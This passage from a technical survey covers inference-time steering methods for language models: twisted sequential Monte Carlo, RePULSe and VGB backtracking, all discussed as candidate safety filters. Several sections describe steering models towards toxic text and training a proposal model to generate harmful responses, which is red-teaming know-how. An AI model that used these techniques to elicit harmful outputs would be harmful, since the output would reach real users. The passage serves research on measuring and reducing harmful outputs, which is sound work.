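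Using the judge to choose the last token would require scoring one finished response for every token in the vocabulary. The program instead draws the last token using a learned approximation of the judge, runs the real judge once on the result, and multiplies the weight by the ratio of the two scores.

Zhao and colleagues add a small three-layer network to the frozen base model to get a twist for every possible next token at once, with little added computation. A single linear layer was too limited to learn good twists. A separate copy of the whole model roughly doubled the computation for each forward pass and didn't always do better, though they used one for their main toxicity comparison.

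### Contrastive twist learning

Any loss that trains a value estimate can train a twist, including FUDGE's final labels and next-step targets. Zhao and colleagues propose another loss, which compares two distributions over prefixes at each length t. One is the target's distribution of openings, σₜ. The other is the distribution that the current twists imply, πₜ, which is proportional to p(prefix) × ψ(prefix). The loss is

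Σₜ KL(σₜ ‖ πₜ)

This direction of the KL divergence heavily penalises twists that nearly exclude an opening the target contains. In the dog example, B begins 28.4% of the target's responses. If the twists reduced B's share to 0.1%, the loss would be 1.36, and it would grow without limit as the share approached zero. The opposite direction, KL(πₜ ‖ σₜ), would give 0.33 and would stay below 0.34 even if B disappeared completely.

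Zhao and colleagues chose this direction hoping that errors in the early twists would not make the sampler aggressively prune prefixes that would have ended well. Overrating a prefix wastes some particles, but the judge can still reject the responses that continue it, whereas the sampler can't recover a good prefix once it has lost all its particles.

Training reduces the loss by raising the twist on prefixes drawn from the target and lowering it on prefixes drawn from the distribution that the current twists imply. The twists stop changing when the two effects balance. To get the target prefixes, the program weights complete responses with the real judge and then cuts them to length t. The other prefixes are drawn using the current twists alone, so those that the network overrates appear too often and their twists fall.

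FUDGE's loss, in contrast, uses text the base model writes. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) argues that such training can leave twists inaccurate where the target has most of its probability. This is a serious problem when the base model rarely writes text that is likely under the target, but it matters less when most responses are already safe, because the two distributions then overlap heavily.

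### Sampling toxic stories

Zhao and colleagues tested the method by using it to find harmful text, with the story model and toxicity classifier from the section on FUDGE. In the first test, the target kept only ten-token continuations with more than a 99% chance of being toxic, which the base model very rarely writes.

Importance sampling with the base model as the proposal generally found none. With learned twists, resampling and enough particles, SMC sampled almost exactly from the target, even though the base model still proposed the tokens. Using the twists in the proposal reduced the number of particles needed by orders of magnitude.

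With that proposal, resampling neither helped nor hurt. Most of the gain therefore came from better token choices, which don't require several particles to interact. The twists were apparently accurate enough over ten tokens that resampling had little to correct.

Zhao and colleagues bounded log Z from both sides to judge how close the samples were to the target. The logarithm of an unbiased estimate of Z is, on average, at most log Z, which gives a lower bound. They got an upper bound by placing one exact sample from the target among the particles and keeping it through every resampling step. A small gap between the bounds guarantees that SMC's output is close to the target in both directions of the KL divergence. This is a stricter test than the average reward used in most steering papers, because a method can earn a high reward while writing only a few kinds of response.

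The second test, with 20-token stories, is the comparison of training losses described in the section on FUDGE. It measured the proposals alone, without resampling. The table adds SIXO, which trains a classifier to tell target samples from base-model samples, and DPG and PPO, which train the proposal directly, without twists.

| Training method | KL(proposal ‖ target) | KL(target ‖ proposal) |
|---|---|---|
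| Contrastive twists | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| Next-step targets | 1.52 | 1.42 |
| SIXO | 1.71 | 1.98 |
| FUDGE's final labels | 3.24 | 2.00 |
| DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 |

The contrastive loss clearly gives the best twists here, but DPG, which uses no twists, does about as well. On another task, where the model had to fill a gap before a given ending, DPG's divergences were much lower, at 13.27 and 4.90 against 23.93 and 8.87 for contrastive twists. Zhao and colleagues conclude that DPG may be preferable when exact samples from the target are available. Such samples are often available in safety steering, because every safe response from the base model is an exact sample from the target.

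SMC uses the final score to correct errors in the twist, so it cannot correct errors in the final score itself. When the classifier's score was raised to the tenth power to favour toxic text more strongly, SMC produced a longer story about a little girl who gets her thumb stuck in her shoe and goes to hospital for a bandage. The classifier gave this harmless story a roughly 88% chance of being toxic, probably because of words such as "suck", "hurt" and "cry".

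In *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) used the same story model and classifier with the stronger target. Exact sampling accepted only 0.06% of the base model's stories, compared with 0.99% for the ordinary toxicity score. Contrastive training worked poorly when the target was this rare. They therefore trained the story model on its own SMC output, learned new twists for the changed model and repeated the process. An extra factor in the SMC weights kept the target the same. The proposal's divergence from the target fell from 7.97 to 7.03 in the first round but only to 7.02 in the second. This approach changes the model's parameters, so it loses one of the main advantages of steering.

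Text diffusion models, which fill in masked text over many passes instead of writing from left to right, show a similar pattern. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues steered such models towards toxic text. Without steering, 0.3% of the texts were toxic. Picking the best of several finished texts raised this to 2.2%, and SMC raised it to 25%. Letting each of the four particles try eight candidates at every step raised it to about 40%. The gains were smaller for longer texts. With eight particles, plain SMC made 57% of texts toxic when the classifier scored 50 tokens, but 29% when it scored 300. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (2025) also steered towards toxicity and reached 64.7% with eight particles.

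### From finding harm to avoiding it

Zhao and colleagues warn that "a single sign change" turns a sampler of harmless text into a sampler of harmful text. The same algebra applies to both, including the cancellation of the twists and the unbiased estimate of Z. The large gains in the toxicity tests came from sampling rare toxic stories, so they don't carry over as easily to safe chat responses, which usually aren't rare.

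Suppose a typical prefix has a 1% risk of ending in harm and one particle has reached a prefix with a 10% risk. When the program steers towards harm, the exact twist rises from 0.01 to 0.10, so this particle gets ten times the weight of the others. When it steers away from harm, the twist falls from 0.99 to 0.90, so the particle loses only 9% of its weight. Resampling would then hardly change the mix of particles, and nearly all the protection would come from the judge's final check.

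The target requires this, since it keeps the safe 90% of the continuations. But it means SMC uses a lot of computation to avoid ordinary harm. In the HH-RLHF tests of value-filtered decoding, 84% of the base model's responses were harmless, so drawing complete responses until one passed would take about 1.2 attempts on average.

The toxicity tests are a better guide to prompts on which the base model almost never responds safely. InferenceGuard's tests suggested that such prompts are common for a model without safety training. Good twists could save a lot of sampling on these prompts, but they would be hard to train. With a 0-or-1 judge, contrastive training gets no signal until the program finds its first safe response, as Zhao and colleagues note for their 99% toxicity target. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026)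 describes the same difficulty for diffusion models, where most particles start in low-scoring regions and the estimates vary widely when the target is far from the base model.

Sampling towards harm can also estimate how often a model would produce a rare harmful response, which ordinary testing might never reveal. It could supply the examples of late harm that scorers lack. The importance weights would determine how much to discount each example, so that the scorer didn't learn to overestimate the risk.

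### RePULSe

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) uses harmful samples to train the model itself. Its method, RePULSe, addresses a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning, which directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model writes it. As training makes bad responses rarer, the model gets fewer corrections for those that remain.

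RePULSe trains a second model to find them. This proposal aims at the distribution

σ(y) ∝ p(y) × e^(−β × r(y))

where p is the current version of the model in training, r is a reward model's score and β controls the preference for low rewards. The proposal learns with a modified form of the contrastive loss, because it should cover as many kinds of bad response as possible. Each training step combines an ordinary reinforcement-learning update with a second update that lowers the probability of the bad responses. RePULSe weights the proposal's complete responses by importance sampling and doesn't resample partial ones.

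In a small test, DistilGPT2 continued "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the total probability of a list of mostly swear words could be calculated exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first but only slightly after that. With RePULSe, the probability kept falling to a much lower level, while the average reward was nearly the same.

Two larger tests used a 135-million-parameter model writing up to 20 tokens and a 1-billion-parameter model writing up to 100. The 20,000 training prompts included ordinary and adversarial ones. Each RePULSe step needs two sets of samples, so with an equal sampling budget it made half as many updates as the other methods. RePULSe still gave a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of very low-scoring responses, though for the smaller model this held only when that rate was low. It also seemed to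 make the models more resistant to an automated attack that appends a misleading string to the prompt, but that test covered only ten prompts.

These results have several limits. The same reward model guided the training and defined which responses counted as bad. The advantage depended on training that had nearly converged. In settings where the models were still improving, ordinary methods with twice as many updates did much better. A model that rarely writes anything bad may give the proposal too little to learn from. The proposal is a model trained to produce harmful text, so it could do damage if somebody stole or released it.

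RePULSe has an advantage for delayed harm because it judges complete responses during training and needs no forecast while a user is waiting. A poor proposal makes training less efficient but doesn't directly expose users to harm. However, if the proposal never produces a certain kind of late harm, training doesn't directly correct it, and responses of 20 or 100 tokens leave little room for late harm to appear.

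### Use as a safety filter

No published study seems to have measured how well twisted SMC works as a safety filter in a deployed chat system. The language-model experiments above either steer towards toxic text or use sampled harmful text for training. They show that the method can sample rare text of a kind identified by a classifier, but they don't measure how often it would prevent harm to users or how many good answers it would lose.

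A deployed filter would also have practical drawbacks that don't arise in these experiments. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that the system must generate all K particles for each prompt, although only one can become the answer. The user would usually have to wait as well, because the program can't determine which first sentence it will return until the surviving particles share the same opening. If it displays a first sentence early, it can no longer switch to a particle that begins differently when harm appears.

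## How many partial responses sequential Monte Carlo needs when its predictions are wrong

In SMC, the judge's final score corrects errors in the twist only for particles (partial responses) that survive to the end. A poor twist therefore takes more computation, because the program has to write more particles at once to make it less likely that resampling deletes every safe opening.

### Balanced weights and lost openings

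SMC programs usually use the effective sample size, the measure of evenness from the previous section, to determine when to resample. Suppose one of 16 particles has half the total weight and the other 15 share the rest equally. The effective sample size is then 3.75, lower than for four equally weighted particles. Many programs resample when it drops below half the number of particles, here 8. Resampling gives all 16 copies the same weight and brings the effective sample size back to 16, but on average only about seven of the 16 original openings survive.

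The effective sample size depends only on the weights, so it doesn't measure this loss. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) counts lineages instead, where a lineage is all the particles descended from one starting particle, and shows that resampling removes lineages even when the weights are equal. If the program draws each copy independently, 16 equally weighted particles keep only 10.3 lineages on average, because some particles get no copies by chance. Later rounds can remove more lineages but never restore one. With equal weights throughout, all 16 particles would descend from a single one after about 30 rounds on average, and uneven weights speed this up. Drawing the copies at evenly spaced points avoids the loss when the weights are equal, but still deletes low-weight particles when the weights are uneven.

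Ahmadi and colleagues ran 16 particles on school maths problems with two text diffusion models. On average, only 5.2 of the 16 lineages survived with LLaDA-1.5 and 1.1 with Dream-7B. Copies of one particle can still end differently, but they share everything their common ancestor had written, which in an ordinary left-to-right model is the opening of the text. If that shared opening makes harm nearly certain, 16 particles are hardly better than one.

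### Flat and misleading twists

A flat twist gives every particle the same score until the end. SMC with a flat twist is no better than drawing whole responses, as long as the program resamples only when the weights are uneven (see the previous section). Suppose the opening of a response determines whether it ends safely, and one opening in ten is safe. Then 16 particles produce at least one safe response 81% of the time.

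A program that resamples after every token does much worse. If it draws the copies independently, nearly every run has only one lineage left after 100 tokens, and the chance of a safe response falls to about 10%.

A misleading twist can do similar damage in a single round. Suppose somebody sends a hostile prompt, and the 16 particles have these openings after one sentence:

| Opening | Particles | Twist | True chance of a safe ending |
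|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth disclaimer | 4 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Openly harmful | 10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Warning that mentions poison | 2 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

If the program finished all 16 responses, at least one would be safe 99% of the time. But the effective sample size is 5.3, so the program resamples, and in 69% of runs it deletes both warnings. The overall chance of getting a safe response falls to about 38%. A warning that survives and ends safely has a final weight 19 times that of a disclaimer that ends safely. This larger weight keeps SMC's estimate of Z correct on average over many runs, but a user gets the result of only one run. A flat twist would have been safer here because it would have kept all 16 openings.

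### Zhu and Lu's particle counts

How many particles are enough for a twist with errors of a given size? Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, answer this with four quantities:

- T is the number of steps in the response, where a step may be a token or a sentence.
- e limits the Bellman error. At every prefix, the twist and the average twist one step later differ by at most a factor of 1 + e.
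- L is the largest factor by which the twist can rise or fall in one step.
- d is the allowed total variation distance between the program's output and the target.

In the previous section, a prefix had a twist of 0.80 while its continuations averaged 0.645. The ratio is 1.24, so this prefix alone would make e at least 0.24.

Zhu and Lu first prove a lower bound that applies to any program that draws next steps from the base model and scores prefixes. In the worst case, getting within a distance of 1/3 of the target takes computation proportional to at least

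(1 + e)^(2T/3)

In the proof, most of the target's probability is reached through one particular sequence of choices, so a program that tries too few paths will probably miss it. With no limit on the Bellman error, the same formula has L in place of 1 + e. For a response of 500 steps, the formula gives about 28 partial responses when e = 0.01 and about 12 million when e = 0.05. Longer responses therefore need twists that are more consistent from one step to the next, with e shrinking roughly as 1/T.

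Zhu and Lu next show that when a single particle chooses its steps by FUDGE's rule, its distance from the target is at most 2Te. They infer that this kind of guidance is too weak once e exceeds 1/(2T). I don't think that follows, because the bound is then above 1, the largest possible distance, so we can't tell from it whether the method works.

For SMC in which the base model proposes the steps, they prove that this number of particles is enough:

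L⁶ × T × (1 + e)^(6(T − 1)) / (2d)

The next table uses L = 2, T = 20 and d = 0.1. The lower bound leaves out an unknown constant and applies to the looser distance of 1/3.

| e | Lower bound on computation | Single-particle distance, at most | Sufficient particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.4 | about 19,900 |
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 2 (no information) | about 1.67 million |

These particle counts are enough for the worst case, but they are not practical requirements. The formula has to cover every twist within the two limits, and both limits apply at every prefix, including those the base model would almost never write. Even with e = 0, it gives 6,400 particles, although one response sampled with exact values would be enough. The count also depends heavily on L, falling from 19,900 to about 550 when L is lowered from 2 to 1.1.

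Experiments use far fewer particles than the theory requires. *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests one to four particles on two large text diffusion models and usually gets the best results with three or four. These results are compatible with the theory because the tests measure benchmark performance, while the theory concerns distance from a target distribution.

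### Yes-or-no judges

At the last step, the judge's score replaces the twist. If that score is 0, the twist falls by an infinite factor, so L is infinite and the formula gives no finite number of particles.

The softer target from the first section, which gives safe responses a score of e^λ and harmful ones a score of 1, avoids the infinity but can still require an enormous number of particles, even when the twist is exactly right throughout. A reply about voting can be almost certain to end safely until it gives the wrong closing time. Its twist then falls from nearly e^λ to 1 in one token. With λ = 2, L is about 7.4 and L⁶ is about 163,000, compared with 64 for L = 2.

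When a reply commits to harm early but looks harmless, the difficulty increases e instead. Suppose a surface score for the reply that reveals where a woman can be found stays at 0.95 until the walk home appears, then drops to 0. Once the reply has given her training evenings, the base model adds the walk home 70% of the time. The average score one step later is therefore 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, and e is about 2.3. At every earlier step, the Bellman error is zero because a constant score equals its average. A small Bellman error on harmless text is thus poor evidence that a twist can forecast harm.

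The infinite L is more of a problem for the theorem than for the algorithm. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* explains that a program can discard a particle whose score can no longer rise above zero, such as a finished harmful response.

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a bound that tolerates zeros. They limit only how far the true value can rise in one step, by a factor C, and let it fall freely. They also measure the twist's errors on average instead of at the worst prefix. If σ is the target's distribution over openings of some length and π is the distribution that the twists imply, the error at that length is

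D = Σ σ(prefix)² / π(prefix) − 1

which is large when the twists underrate openings that are common in the target. With N particles, SMC's distance from the target is at most

√(C / N) × (T + Σ √D)

For the two opening sentences about the barking dog, the misleading surface scores give D = 0.18. For the hostile prompt above, D is about 41, mostly because the twist nearly excludes the warnings. That step would add 6.4 to the bracket, on top of the 1 that every step contributes.

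The bound sometimes requires more particles than Zhu and Lu's formula. With exact twists, C = 2, T = 20 and a distance of 0.1, it requires 80,000, compared with 6,400 from the formula. Its advantage is that errors add up over the response instead of multiplying. C can still be large. For example, if one token can raise a prefix's value from 0.01 to 1, C is 100. Golowich and colleagues can relax this limit to an average.

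They also show that even with exact twists, SMC can need a number of particles that grows at least as fast as √T when the base model proposes the tokens. A version that randomly accepts or redraws each extension, according to the change in the twist, avoids this growth. But if the twists are wrong by even a constant factor, any method that doesn't look ahead needs more particles as responses get longer, though the proven growth is very slow.

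In a test where one prompt's responses had to imitate another's, SMC's sampling error followed the quantities in the theory. But on maths problems, twists with a larger estimated error often gave higher accuracy. Neither test involved harmful text, so we don't know whether D would predict how often SMC returns a harmful response.

### Looking ahead and rewriting copies

If the twist depends only on the text so far, one remedy is to sample some of the text that might follow. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for ordinary left-to-right models, but only where resampling has produced copies with low rewards. The program rewrites the last block of such a copy, samples two short rollouts from both the old and the new version, and accepts the new version with a probability that depends on how promising the two versions look. Statisticians call this a rejuvenation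 move because it makes identical particles different again.

With 16 particles and the same rewards, adding rollouts and rewriting to SMC raised accuracy by 9.1 to 15.3 percentage points on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and by 2.6 to 8.8 points on the maths benchmark MATH500.

A test on 82 programming problems varied the number of particles from 2 to 128. Without rollouts and rewriting, SMC stopped improving at 16 particles, with 73% of problems solved. With them, it kept improving and reached 94%, using about 144,000 tokens per problem. This suggests that extra particles add little when the score doesn't account for how a partial response will continue. The test can't separate the effects of rollouts and rewriting because the full method always uses both.

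The method rewrites only the most recent block, which was 64 tokens for code and 512 for maths. Rewriting that block may not prevent delayed harm if an earlier paragraph made the harm nearly certain. The programming rewards came from running unit tests, which give a more reliable signal than most safety classifiers can.

### Several candidates for each particle

Nested SMC tries several next steps for each particle before choosing one. The average score of these candidates estimates how promising the particle is, with less noise than a single draw. The fully adapted version computes these averages before resampling, so copies of a promising particle can take different next steps.

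Yadala Chanchu and colleagues included both versions in their toxicity tests on a text diffusion model. Scoring longer passages delays the signal, because early guesses about the finished text become less reliable. The table shows the share of toxic texts with eight particles and eight candidates for each.

| Tokens scored | Plain SMC | Nested SMC | Fully adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% | 70% | 68% |
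| 100 | 40% | 50% | 51% |
| 300 | 29% | 30% | 47% |

At 300 tokens, the ordinary nested version loses its advantage, while the fully adapted one keeps a large advantage. With 150 texts per setting, a gap of 17 or 18 points is unlikely to be chance, but it comes from one small model and one classifier. Among the recent variants, this experiment provides the most direct evidence on delayed signals and is the only one to use harmful text.

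The method may need more computation with left-to-right models. A diffusion model predicts all the missing text at every step, so the program gets a guess at the finished response with little extra computation. A left-to-right model would have to generate rollouts to get the same information, or rely on a trained twist.

### Keeping light particles

Other methods delete fewer particles based on early weights, since those weights may be wrong. Standard resampling makes all the weights equal. Chopthin, a method from 2016, lets them stay unequal as long as the largest is at most a chosen multiple of the smallest, about 5.8 in these experiments. It splits heavy particles into copies, leaves those in between alone and keeps each light one with a probability proportional to its weight. In the hostile-prompt example, each of the two warnings would have a 42% chance of surviving a round of Chopthin,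 compared with 17% under standard resampling with independent draws.

In *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested Chopthin with 32 particles on three ordinary left-to-right models and five reasoning and coding benchmarks. The share of problems with at least one correct final response rose in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Final accuracy changed little when the program drew its answer according to the particles' weights, because the correct responses that Chopthin had saved often had low weights. Choosing by majority vote made better use of those responses.

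*Keep the Lineages Alive* adds a floor that raises very low weights before resampling, which introduces some bias. With this floor and Chopthin, Dream-7B kept 4.4 of 16 lineages on the school maths problems instead of 1.1. The share of problems with at least one correct response rose from 78.5% to 89.9%. This share rose in all 12 combinations of diffusion model, weighting method and benchmark, by 1.8 to 25.6 points.

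On the two maths benchmarks, accuracy rose by 2.3 to 8.5 points when the weights reflected the model's own confidence, but changed by between −1.0 and +1.2 points when they came from a separate reward model. Keeping low-weight particles therefore seems to help most when the weights predict the final result poorly.

The increase in problems with at least one correct response matters more for safety than the mixed results for accuracy. A maths program has no answer key when it chooses among its final responses, but a safety program can run its judge on all of them. It therefore needs only one safe response, provided the judge recognises that response as safe and labels the harmful ones correctly.

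### Redrawing steps in a single response

A program can also avoid losing lineages by writing only one response. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that redraws each step until it accepts one. The chance of acceptance depends on how the step's predicted value compares with a learned baseline, which estimates how good the next step could be. Exact rejection sampling uses one fixed ceiling instead, so it rejects far more steps when good outcomes are rare.

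A test of the method on LLaDA, a text diffusion model, used a reward that can change very late. The model had to write a three-sentence story whose sentences began with A, B and C. It can place a full stop in its final pass, and so create or destroy a sentence boundary.

| Method | Stories meeting all three conditions | Steps drawn |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52.0% | 32 |
| Best of two finished stories | 74.6% | 64 |
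| Learned baselines | 81.8% | 51 |
| Exact rejection sampling | 83.2% | 403 |

They then ran SMC with the same value predictions, trying many particle counts and several resampling thresholds. At every setting, the learned baselines matched the reward distribution of exact rejection sampling more closely than SMC did. More frequent resampling raised SMC's average reward but made the final stories more alike.

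The comparison used one prompt and only five SMC runs per setting. Both methods targeted the distribution implied by the learned predictions, not by the true reward, so the test left out SMC's main protection against a misleading twist, which is weighting the finished responses by the real judge's score.

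## VGB: going back when a prediction turns out wrong

Most of the methods so far can redraw the current step but can't undo an earlier one. If the first paragraph of a reply makes harm nearly certain, they can avoid it only by finding a rare safe ending or switching to another partial response they have kept. Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), which writes a single response and sometimes deletes its last step. How often it deletes a step depends on how the estimate for a prefix compares with the estimates for that prefix extended by one step.

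### Small errors that add up

Token-level guidance can fail even when every estimate looks accurate. In the first of two examples, the base model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and the judge accepts any string without a c. A string with no c so far and m letters to go has value (2/3)^m, and the target is an even mix of a's and b's. Suppose the estimates are 10% too high for strings ending in a and exact for all others. Under FUDGE's rule, the model then writes the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%.

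The error is negligible for one letter, but it is in the same direction every time, so it accumulates. The total variation distance from the target is 0.02 for one letter, 0.19 for 100 letters and 0.98 for 10,000. No string contains c, so this error changes only which safe responses appear.

Errors of this size don't have to accumulate. If the estimates satisfied the averaging property, they would be exact values for a slightly different judge, and Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance would then have an upper limit that doesn't depend on length. The estimates in the example break the property. After a b, for instance, the average estimate one letter later is 5% too high. Training a network to predict final labels doesn't ensure that its estimates satisfy the property.

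### An estimate that comes one step late

The second example is a simple model of delayed harm. The original uses strings of 0s and 1s, which we can read as careless and careful sentences. The base model writes each kind with probability 1/2, and a finished response with k careful sentences scores e^k.

Each future sentence multiplies the score by e or by 1 with equal probability, so it multiplies the expected score by (1 + e)/2, or about 1.86. A prefix with k careful sentences and m still to come therefore has the value

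V = e^k × 1.86^m

The value after a careful next sentence is e times the value after a careless one. The base model writes both equally often, so the exact rule gives a careful sentence a probability of e/(1 + e), or 73%.

Now suppose each estimate is correct but one step late, so the estimate for a prefix with a new sentence a is the true value of the prefix without it:

estimate(prefix + a) = V(prefix)

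FUDGE's rule gives sentence a the probability

p(a | prefix) × V(prefix) / Σ p(a′ | prefix) × V(prefix) = p(a | prefix)

where the sum runs over all possible next sentences a′. V(prefix) is the same in every term and cancels, and the probabilities in the sum add up to one. The program therefore writes exactly what the base model would have written, with 50% careful sentences. This last step works for any base model and any judge.

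The estimates are never wrong by more than a factor of 1.86, however long the response is. But the KL divergence between the output and the target grows by 0.12 with every sentence.

The late estimates are still useful. After a careless sentence, the estimates for all the possible next sentences are lower than they would have been after a careful one. FUDGE's rule compares the possible next sentences only with one another, so this drop doesn't affect its choice. SMC can use the drop to remove the particle, and VGB can use it to delete the careless sentence.

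### One move of the walk

VGB treats writing as a walk on the tree of partial responses. From each prefix, the program can add a token or delete the last one, with these weights:

- deleting the last token: estimate(prefix)
- adding token a: p(a | prefix) × estimate(prefix + a)

The program picks each move with probability proportional to the move's weight. At the prompt it can only add a token, and from a finished response it can only go back. In the version with proofs, it also pauses half the time, a technical device that is left out of the figures below.

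Suppose a prefix has an estimate of 0.6, but the estimates for its continuations average only 0.1. The program goes back with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. If the continuations also averaged 0.6, it would go back half the time.

In the example with late estimates, the program goes back 65% of the time after a careless sentence and 41% of the time after a careful one. The estimates come too late to affect which sentence the program chooses, but they still affect whether it keeps that sentence.

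### Why the errors cancel

If the walk runs long enough, its finished responses follow the target distribution even when the estimates along the way are wrong. To see why, let N(prefix) be the sum of all the weights at a prefix, and suppose the walk spends a share of its time there proportional to p(prefix) × N(prefix). The rate of moves from the prefix to the prefix plus a is then proportional to

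p(prefix) × N(prefix) × p(a | prefix) × estimate(prefix + a) / N(prefix) = p(prefix + a) × estimate(prefix + a)

The rate in the other direction is

p(prefix + a) × N(prefix + a) × estimate(prefix + a) / N(prefix + a)

which is the same. Traffic therefore balances on every branch, and the shares of time stay constant. At a finished response y, the only weight is the judge's score s(y), so the share is proportional to p(y) × s(y), as in the target. This argument goes back to a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum introduced in 1989 for sampling solutions to combinatorial problems.

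In the dog example, FUDGE's rule opens with sentence A 86.4% of the time because the surface scores are misleading. With the same scores and an exact judge at the end, a long run of VGB would return responses that open with A 71.6% of the time, the same rate as in the target.

### What the guarantee requires and costs

The main theorem has two conditions. Every estimate for an unfinished prefix must be within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, and the final judge's score must be available exactly. For a response of T steps, VGB then needs about

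T² × (1 + ε)⁴

moves per run, leaving out constants and logarithms. The square comes from the back-and-forth movement. With exact estimates, the program goes back as often as forward, and such a walk needs about T² moves to cover a distance of T.

A run usually ends partway through a response. With exact values, the walk is at a finished response only 1/(2T) of the time. The theorem guarantees a chance of at least 1/(8(1 + ε)T) of ending at one. The program therefore has to repeat the run about T times, which takes about T³ moves in total. Making the walk pause longer at finished responses reduces this to about T². For 20 sentences, T³ is 8,000 and T² is 400. For 500 tokens, they are 125 million and 250,000.

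Golowich and colleagues point out that SMC can extend all its particles at once, so with enough hardware its running time grows only in proportion to T. VGB has to make its moves one after another. They also show how to match a run of VGB with a run of a certain particle method, so the two approaches are closely related.

Delayed harm can make ε very large. Once the reply about the woman has stated which evenings she trains, a surface score of 0.95 is about 3.2 times the true value of 0.30. The fourth power of 3.2 is about 100. If the true value were 0.01, the fourth power of the ratio would be about 81 million. These are worst-case limits. A bad forecast doesn't change the distribution VGB eventually reaches, but the program may take far longer to reach it.

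To estimate the running time in a simple case, suppose an early sentence makes harm certain, and the scorer gives every prefix the same score until the harm appears d steps later. The program goes back whenever every continuation is harmful and otherwise moves forward or back with equal probability, so it takes d² moves on average to return to the bad sentence. That is 100 moves for a delay of ten sentences and 40,000 for a delay of 200 tokens. The program may then choose a bad sentence again.

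A second theorem allows some estimates to be very wrong and doesn't need the exact judge. It requires the estimates to be accurate on average over prefixes from the target, measured both by the ratio of estimate to value and by its inverse. The guarantee is weaker, and the number of moves grows as T⁵. Apart from a fraction δ of the target distribution, every response is guaranteed to appear at least δ / (48T(1 + ε)²) times as often as it does in the target. With 20 steps, exact estimates and δ = 0.1, that is 1/9,600 as often. The program can then draw many responses and use a judge to pick a good one.

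Ordinary training doesn't guarantee even this average accuracy, because it only reduces the average error on text from the base model. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which that error is tiny but the estimates contain no information about the best responses. The base model almost never writes the openings that lead to those responses, so errors there barely affect the average. As with SMC's twists, this problem matters most for hostile prompts that the base model rarely answers safely.

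### Tests on letters, bits and brackets

None of the VGB experiments concerns harmful text. They also simplify the method by stopping at the first finished response, which can bias the output. In the dog example with surface scores, FUDGE would open with A 86.4% of the time and this version of VGB 80%, still above the target's 71.6%.

Rohatgi and colleagues first trained estimates for the task with the letters a, b and c. They tested strings of 5 to 10 letters and repeated each test ten times. VGB's output had a lower KL divergence from the target than the output of FUDGE's rule, and the difference grew as the strings got longer.

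The parity task tests delayed feedback. A response consists of eight to ten blocks of four or five bits. The base model writes all but the last bit of each block at random, then adds a 0 if those bits contain an even number of 1s and a 1 otherwise. The judge accepts the response only if every block ends in 0. The second-to-last bit therefore determines whether the block will end in 0, but simply checking the last bit reveals this one bit later. Neural networks learn this simple check quickly but have great difficulty learning to tell odd counts from even ones, so for much of their training the estimates are effectively one bit late.

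With such estimates, FUDGE's rule gets each block right half the time. If the program has to start again after every mistake, it draws 2,046 blocks on average to get ten right in a row. Redrawing only the failed block would reduce that to 20. In the tests, VGB found an acceptable response faster than FUDGE's rule from the time the networks had learned the simple check until they learned to count. The difference grew with the number and length of the blocks.

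*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) studies going back in general and shows that the number of draws it saves can grow exponentially with the number of steps, as it does with the blocks above. The paper also proves that a program that knows exactly how many more draws it needs on average never has to withdraw more than its latest step, because it can recognise a bad step at once. A program that relies on an estimate and recognises a bad step late may have to go back much further.

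The next task used a small language model trained to write balanced brackets. Its training data contained mostly square brackets, but in the test it had to complete a sequence that began with 16 round ones. Here the program had no exact judge at the end. The table gives results for 3,000 completions per method, so the standard errors for accuracy are below one percentage point.

| Method | Steps drawn | Correct | Different correct completions |
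|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| FUDGE's rule | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Picking the best candidate each time gives the most correct answers but little variety. VGB is nearly as accurate and preserves variety. Adding momentum makes the walk less likely to change direction, which cuts the number of steps by about 80%.

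A further test used an exact final check and 12 prefixes that the base model completed correctly only 1% to 10% of the time. It measured how far the positions of the opening brackets differed from those in the target. The error averaged 0.25 for VGB and 0.39 for FUDGE's rule, with standard errors across prefixes of about 0.02 and 0.03. Adding momentum to VGB removed this advantage.

Drawing complete responses until one passed would have matched the target exactly, but it took 604 steps on average, compared with 416 for VGB. VGB took fewer steps only for prefixes that the base model completed correctly less than about 4% of the time. Most chat models answer safely far more often than that, so VGB is unlikely to save computation on ordinary prompts.

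The evidence is weaker for Python test cases. The error in the distribution of list lengths was 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 for FUDGE's rule, with standard errors of 8.0 and 6.6, so the gap is about twice its standard error. The share of distinct test cases was almost the same, at 37.4% for VGB and 37.0% for FUDGE's rule, with standard errors of 0.3 and 0.4 points.

On this task, VGB was more accurate than FUDGE's rule when the scorer averaged the base model's hidden states over the whole partial response. The advantage disappeared when the scorer used only the last token's hidden state, as many safety probes do.

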